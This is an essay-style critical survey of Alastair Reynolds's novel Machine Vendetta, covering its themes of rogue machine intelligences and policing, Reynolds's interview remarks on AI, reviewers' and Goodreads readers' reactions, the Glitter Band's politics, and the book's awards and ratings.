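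This is particularly a problem for Panoply's answer, because government by consent needs voters who can find out what is going on, and in *Machine Vendetta* even the police can't. The dead witnesses in the Necropolis may also be unreliable, since the Clockmaker can enter it and perhaps change what they remember. Testimony in person, such as Clepsydra's in the first novel, still works.

Panoply makes Aurora surrender by finding something Aurora cares about, the clone, and using it as leverage. Panoply never succeeds in overseeing Aurora, in the sense of knowing what Aurora is doing and correcting it. Such leverage works even on a mind that nobody can see into, but it depends on luck, because the next machine may not care about anyone.

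### What is left of the two people

Dreyfus and his colleagues call the two machines monsters, according to SciFi Mind, but Jeapes wonders whether "some vestige" of the original people survives deep in the algorithms. Jeapes also notices that both machines are strangely attached to Dreyfus.

The answer affects every policy. If nothing human is left, Panoply can destroy the machine as dangerous software with a clear conscience. If a person is still inside it, containment is imprisonment, and Panoply may also be able to appeal to that person.

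The evidence is strongest for Aurora, which gives up an empire to save its clone. But the clone has the body of Aurora Nerval-Lermontov, so Aurora may have been protecting a part of itself. That is a very human motive, but very different from caring about the other 100 million people. Reynolds's glossary describes an alpha-level simulation as "evolving", and even an exact copy can change a great deal over the years.

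The Clockmaker remembers having been Philip Lascaille, and it spared Dreyfus and fought Aurora. It may have done so out of gratitude for Dreyfus's promise of justice, though it also had good reason to attack Aurora, who had just tried to destroy it. By the third novel it is murdering people again, so if Lascaille survives in it, that hasn't made it any safer. In the trilogy, people can bargain with whatever is human in a machine, but they have little reason to trust it.

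### What Reynolds has said about AI

Reynolds is modest about his knowledge of AI. He discusses it most fully in Knych's interview *Alastair Reynolds* (2025), where he says he has followed AI research only through popular science. Three AI conferences had invited him to speak that year, and he had told people he was making it up. He treats AI in his books as "an interesting set of narrative ideas" that can produce stories and moral conflicts, and he claims nothing deeper for it.

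Knych also asked Reynolds whether he was afraid of AI and whether human-level AI might arrive by 2027. He didn't say yes or no to either. He described large language models as a much amplified form of predictive text, impressive but not what he would have called AI at any time in the previous 20 or 30 years. He didn't know whether human-level AI would develop from them or from something else, and he thought the debate already had enough uninformed opinions without him adding another.

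He has much firmer views on AI in the arts. When a reader of his blog asked about image generators around New Year 2023, Reynolds replied that he had tried one, found it unsatisfying and would rather get some paints out. He wrote that AI-generated art and music leave him cold because "we know there's no intention behind it". He was talking about art, not about whether AI is dangerous, and Aurora's intentions are, if anything, what make it a problem.

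By the 2025 interview, Reynolds was angrier. At least 20 of his titles were in a library of pirated books that Meta had used to train its AI, and he worried that cheap machine-written fiction would leave human writers without a living. He didn't want AI-generated books, films or music, even if he couldn't tell the difference. But he saw value in AI that searches large medical databases for patterns no human would find.

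His comments on The Cyberdelic Podcast, from about 2023, come closest to the trilogy's concern with who controls what people see. He had written a story about augmented reality in which a couple can no longer read a magazine together because each of them sees different advertisements. He was criticizing free technology that makes money from people's attention, and he compared it to social media. The danger he had in mind came from businesses, and the story doesn't depend on any machine having desires of its own.

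More recently, Zurich Insurance commissioned Reynolds to write a story about the world of 2050, with a brief to look at where life might get better (Reynolds, 2026, *January update*). The futurologist Tom Cheesewright supplied forecasts on subjects including health care, work and AI, and Reynolds built the story around half a dozen of them.

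## What critics and readers made of the novel

Orbit published *Machine Vendetta* in the United States on 16 January 2024 as a 416-page trade paperback, according to its parent company, Hachette Book Group. Deeming gives the same date for the British edition, from Gollancz, but another listing gives 18 January. The later date is probably right, because it was a Thursday, when British publishers usually release new books.

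When Reynolds delivered the manuscript in November 2022, he announced that he would write nothing more about Dreyfus or the Revelation Space universe for the foreseeable future. The book completed his ten-novel contract, and he meant to write standalone novels for at least the next few years, but he then told a reader that a short story or novella was still possible. Neal, a reader on Goodreads, remembers that Reynolds once planned five Dreyfus books.

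Reynolds has kept to his plan so far. Hachette Book Group's *Cover Launch* announced *Halcyon Years*, a standalone novel about a private investigator on a starship, for January 2026. The next novel is due in January 2027, and Hachette Book Group's *New Alastair Reynolds Novel #2* also calls it a standalone. Big Green Bookshop's *SIGNED Merlin's Way by Alastair Reynolds* gives its title and describes its hero Merlin's search for a weapon against the Huskers, who are wiping out human colonies. Merlin is an old character, dating back to stories from 2000, but he isn't part of Revelation Space. The only recent Revelation Space books are two volumes of short fiction. Hachette UK's *The Revelation Space Collection Volume 1* lists stories such as "A Spy in Europa" and "Galactic North", which first appeared in the 1990s.

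### The main reviews

In a starred review, *Publishers Weekly* called the novel "touching and spectacularly intricate". Letson reviewed it for *Locus* in May 2024, favourably according to Grossberg. Jeapes thought Reynolds's real triumph was the contrast between the harsh surroundings of the habitats and the humanity of the people in them. Deeming finished the book "emotionally exhausted" and planned to reread the series. Clegg gave it five stars. Mark Yon, reviewing it for SFFWorld, was more restrained, calling it "solidly entertaining", though he thought the trilogy had gained depth with each book.

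Reviewers disagree about whether a newcomer can start with *Machine Vendetta*. Publishers Weekly says yes, and Yon and Clegg both found that Reynolds fills in the background. Deeming advises new readers to begin with *Aurora Rising*, and Resolute Reader says that much of the background goes unexplained. Grossberg's review is the best evidence, because this was the first Reynolds novel he had read. He followed it and wanted to read more. Still, a newcomer can miss much of the feeling, since the death of a character who survived two earlier books means less to someone who has just met that character.

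Opinions also differ on the pace. Clegg praises the quick start, with three major incidents in the first few chapters. Last Page Books calls the same opening low-key, and Vadim, on Goodreads, complains that this long book takes almost a third of its length to get going. Both descriptions are fair, because the disasters come at once but the investigation turns up very little for a long time, so readers who want answers have to be patient. Dan Trefethen, also on Goodreads, only started racing through the book a little after halfway.

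Grossberg says the novel has less world-building and more action than the earlier ones, while Yev says most of the action scenes are gone. Yev is the more reliable source on this point, having read the earlier books.

### Moving, or too neat?

Yon suspected that such a definite ending would divide readers, and it did. Jeapes found it "unexpected, emotional and most satisfying", and credits details that Reynolds plants early and uses later, first to give the reader hope and then to deliver the blow. Clegg enjoyed the book as much as anyone but thought the ending tied everything up "almost too neatly in just a few pages".

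Reviewers may be reacting to different parts of the ending. The last chapters cover both Aurora's defeat and the farewell to Dreyfus, and Vadim judged the two separately. He found the showdown with the machines an underwhelming technical victory. He had already settled on a lower rating when the farewell in the last few pages touched him and changed his mind.

Hank, another Goodreads reader, found the final chess match too complicated to absorb. Daniel objected, more seriously, that Reynolds hadn't developed the characters enough to make the solution believable. Aurora surrenders because of what it feels for its clone, so readers need to see some sign of that feeling beforehand, however clever Panoply's plan is. Jeapes would presumably answer that Reynolds did prepare readers for this, but if so, the preparation didn't convince Daniel.

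The mystery kept Deeming guessing until the end, but Trefethen solved it early and thought Reynolds had telegraphed it. Geek Chocolate suggests that people who know Reynolds's work well may see the patterns forming. Yev identifies one such pattern, saying that questions about who somebody really is may be Reynolds's favourite plot device. In this novel, Reynolds includes a scene that intervenes in the reader's speculation about one character's identity. Familiarity with his work can't fully explain why some readers solve the mystery early, though, because Deeming regularly rereads *Aurora Rising* and was still surprised.

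### How deep the novel goes

The blog Resolute Reader found the novel fun but "a little shallow". It says that Reynolds doesn't explore some of his big ideas very well and that a couple of characters seem to be there only to move the plot along, but it doesn't specify which ideas or characters.

Vadim makes a similar complaint in more detail. He thinks Reynolds wastes Panoply, an unusual institution, because the story never creates a difficult conflict between enforcing the law and respecting the limits of the force's authority. He finds Dreyfus, Thalia, Sparver and Aumonier all upright and just, and the attempts to make some of them morally grey don't work for him. He also says the habitats are hard to tell apart, except for some fascinating details.

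Anna, on Goodreads, thinks the series stands out for its serious treatment of the politics of law enforcement. Panoply has a precise remit, yet its work is never straightforward. She also enjoys exploring the habitats. Trefethen noticed how far the prefects go to protect their integrity and wondered whether Reynolds was responding to recent stories of police abuse.

Vadim goes too far when he says there are no real dilemmas, since Dreyfus's secret bargain with Aurora creates one for him and another for the prefect he confides in. But Vadim has a point about the characters. Readers who never doubt that the prefects mean well can easily forgive them for keeping secrets or exceeding their powers, which makes the question of who should check them less pressing.

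Readers disagreed about the characters, partly because they expected different things from a thriller. Rachel, a Goodreads reviewer who gave the novel three stars, wanted them more fleshed out and thought a small-scale mystery wasted Reynolds's talent for epic worlds. SciFi Mind argues that he shows character through action rather than introspection, citing a call in which a superior challenges Thalia for reopening the Cranach case. She has to avoid antagonising him, slighting the woman she mentored or saying the wrong thing about the man who mentored her. The scene suggests that the prefects have inner lives even though Reynolds rarely stops to describe them.

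### Another story about evil AI

Trefethen says he is "a little jaded on evil AI stories" but found Reynolds's approach different and intriguing. He doesn't explain the difference, but it may be that there are two machines, each the main obstacle to the other. Jeapes considers that conflict the real subject of all three books. The final confrontation with both machines disappointed Vadim. Jamie, on Goodreads, found the contest with a devious and nearly all-knowing AI thrilling and thought this was the best book of the series.

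Some reviewers connect the machines with recent technology. Last Page Books says that Reynolds was ahead of his time when the series began and that an Aurora or a Clockmaker is "no longer such a fanciful idea". SciFi Mind says the way the two develop drives of their own could come from today's worries about generative AI. The comparison fits the machines' behaviour better than their origins. Aurora started as a copy of one woman, rather than as a system trained on a mass of text or given a task, and Panoply's victory depends on that.

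The speech that relieves citizens of the burden of voting reminded the reader Spad53 of something a well-known American ex-president had said shortly before the review, in the summer of 2024. Reynolds had written the novel well before then, so Spad53 jokingly credits him with clairvoyance.

### Is the Glitter Band libertarian?

Letson called the Glitter Band "radically voluntarist" in his review of *Elysium Fire* and, as quoted by Grossberg, "radically volunteerist-libertarian" in his review of *Machine Vendetta*. He describes it this way because the Common Articles leave so much to each habitat, however strange or pathological the result. He also quotes a supporter of the system in *Elysium Fire* who calls it "anarchy within sensible limits".

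Grossberg, who founded the Libertarian Futurist Society, calls this mostly accurate but thinks it overstates how free the citizens are. He is concerned about the freedom to leave and about how majorities can use the polls to tyrannise everyone else. He compares the Glitter Band to the framework in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people form many different communities and none imposes its way of life on the rest.

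Nozick allows a community to be very strict with its members, provided they chose to join and can leave. So neither a habitat's oddness nor its harsh rules count against Letson's description. Grossberg himself gives a good example in Letson's favor. Minty, a humanoid with a prehensile tail who looks rather like a flying monkey, has chosen to give up all but the necessities of life. A visiting prefect wonders whether Minty ever wants more, but decides it would be insulting to ask.

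Nobody can escape the "voluntary tyranny" in the earlier novel, which counts against calling the Glitter Band libertarian. It is libertarian for people like Minty, who chose their lives, but much less so for anyone who can't get out. By Nozick's standard, one more article guaranteeing the right to leave would do a lot to settle the argument.

Resolute Reader's phrase "benevolent dictatorship" refers to Panoply, the police force, rather than to the habitats. The blog says that citizens are supposed to control Panoply democratically but that it doesn't always work that way, though it gives no example. It also wrongly calls Panoply a non-lethal force. Jeapes's phrase "ruthlessly benevolent" is more accurate, since he notes that prefects will kill to protect people's democratic rights. Geek Chocolate says Panoply "imposes order by majority consent", a phrase with a real tension in it, because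 the minority gets the same order without having agreed to it. None of this contradicts Letson, because a police force can be overbearing about a few rules and still leave people alone in everything else.

### Awards and ratings

Members of the Libertarian Futurist Society nominated *Machine Vendetta* for the 2025 Prometheus Award for Best Novel, which honours fiction about the conflict between liberty and power. It was one of 11 nominees but not one of the five finalists. Any member may nominate a book, and a committee of 12, chaired by Grossberg, picks the finalists, according to the society's *2025 Prometheus Award Finalists Chosen for Best Novel* (2025). Michael Flynn's *In the Belly of the Whale* won, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Prometheus Awards 2025* (2025).

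A novel about a machine that takes away the vote seems a natural candidate, and the society didn't explain in its announcement why it missed the shortlist. Grossberg had called it one of the best science fiction novels he had read in years, but he specified that he was judging it purely as hard science fiction, without regard to the award. This may mean the committee doubted the novel's politics more than its quality, though Grossberg was only one of 12 judges.

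*Machine Vendetta* has no entry in the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Alastair Reynolds Chronology*, which runs to July 2026. *The Prefect* had a BSFA nomination and came 15th in the Locus Awards, and *Elysium Fire* came 10th. The database's *Locus Awards 2025* (2025) lists only the top ten science fiction novels, so *Machine Vendetta* could have placed lower. Grossberg (2025), writing for the review site *SF2 Concatenation*, reports that the site included it among its eight best science fiction books of 2024.

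Readers have been generous. Goodreads' *Revelation Space Series* gave these figures in May 2026:

| Novel | Average rating out of 5 | Ratings | Written reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Prefect* / *Aurora Rising* | 4.17 | 21,931 | 978 |
| *Elysium Fire* | 4.07 | 7,845 | 548 |
| *Machine Vendetta* | 4.28 | 4,327 | 286 |

*Machine Vendetta* has the highest average Goodreads rating in the series, 4.28, but about a fifth as many ratings as the first book, *The Prefect*. Part of the gap is because *The Prefect* has been out for much longer. The rest probably comes from people who stopped reading the series, and those who disliked the first book are the most likely to have stopped. If the readers who continued had given *The Prefect* an average of 4.4, for example, they would have liked the third book less, despite its higher overall average. Goodreads doesn't publish a separate average for those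 readers.

*Elysium Fire* also had a loyal readership from the first novel but scored lower than it did, so loyal readers don't guarantee a higher score. The third book's higher score may therefore partly reflect a better book, though some readers disappointed by *Elysium Fire* will have given up before reaching it.

Luke Burrage, a loyal reader who hosts a science fiction review podcast, gave the novel three stars because he expects much more from Reynolds than "fine" and "good". He and his co-host Juliane mostly enjoyed it, but they spent a whole episode trying to work out why they weren't fully satisfied.
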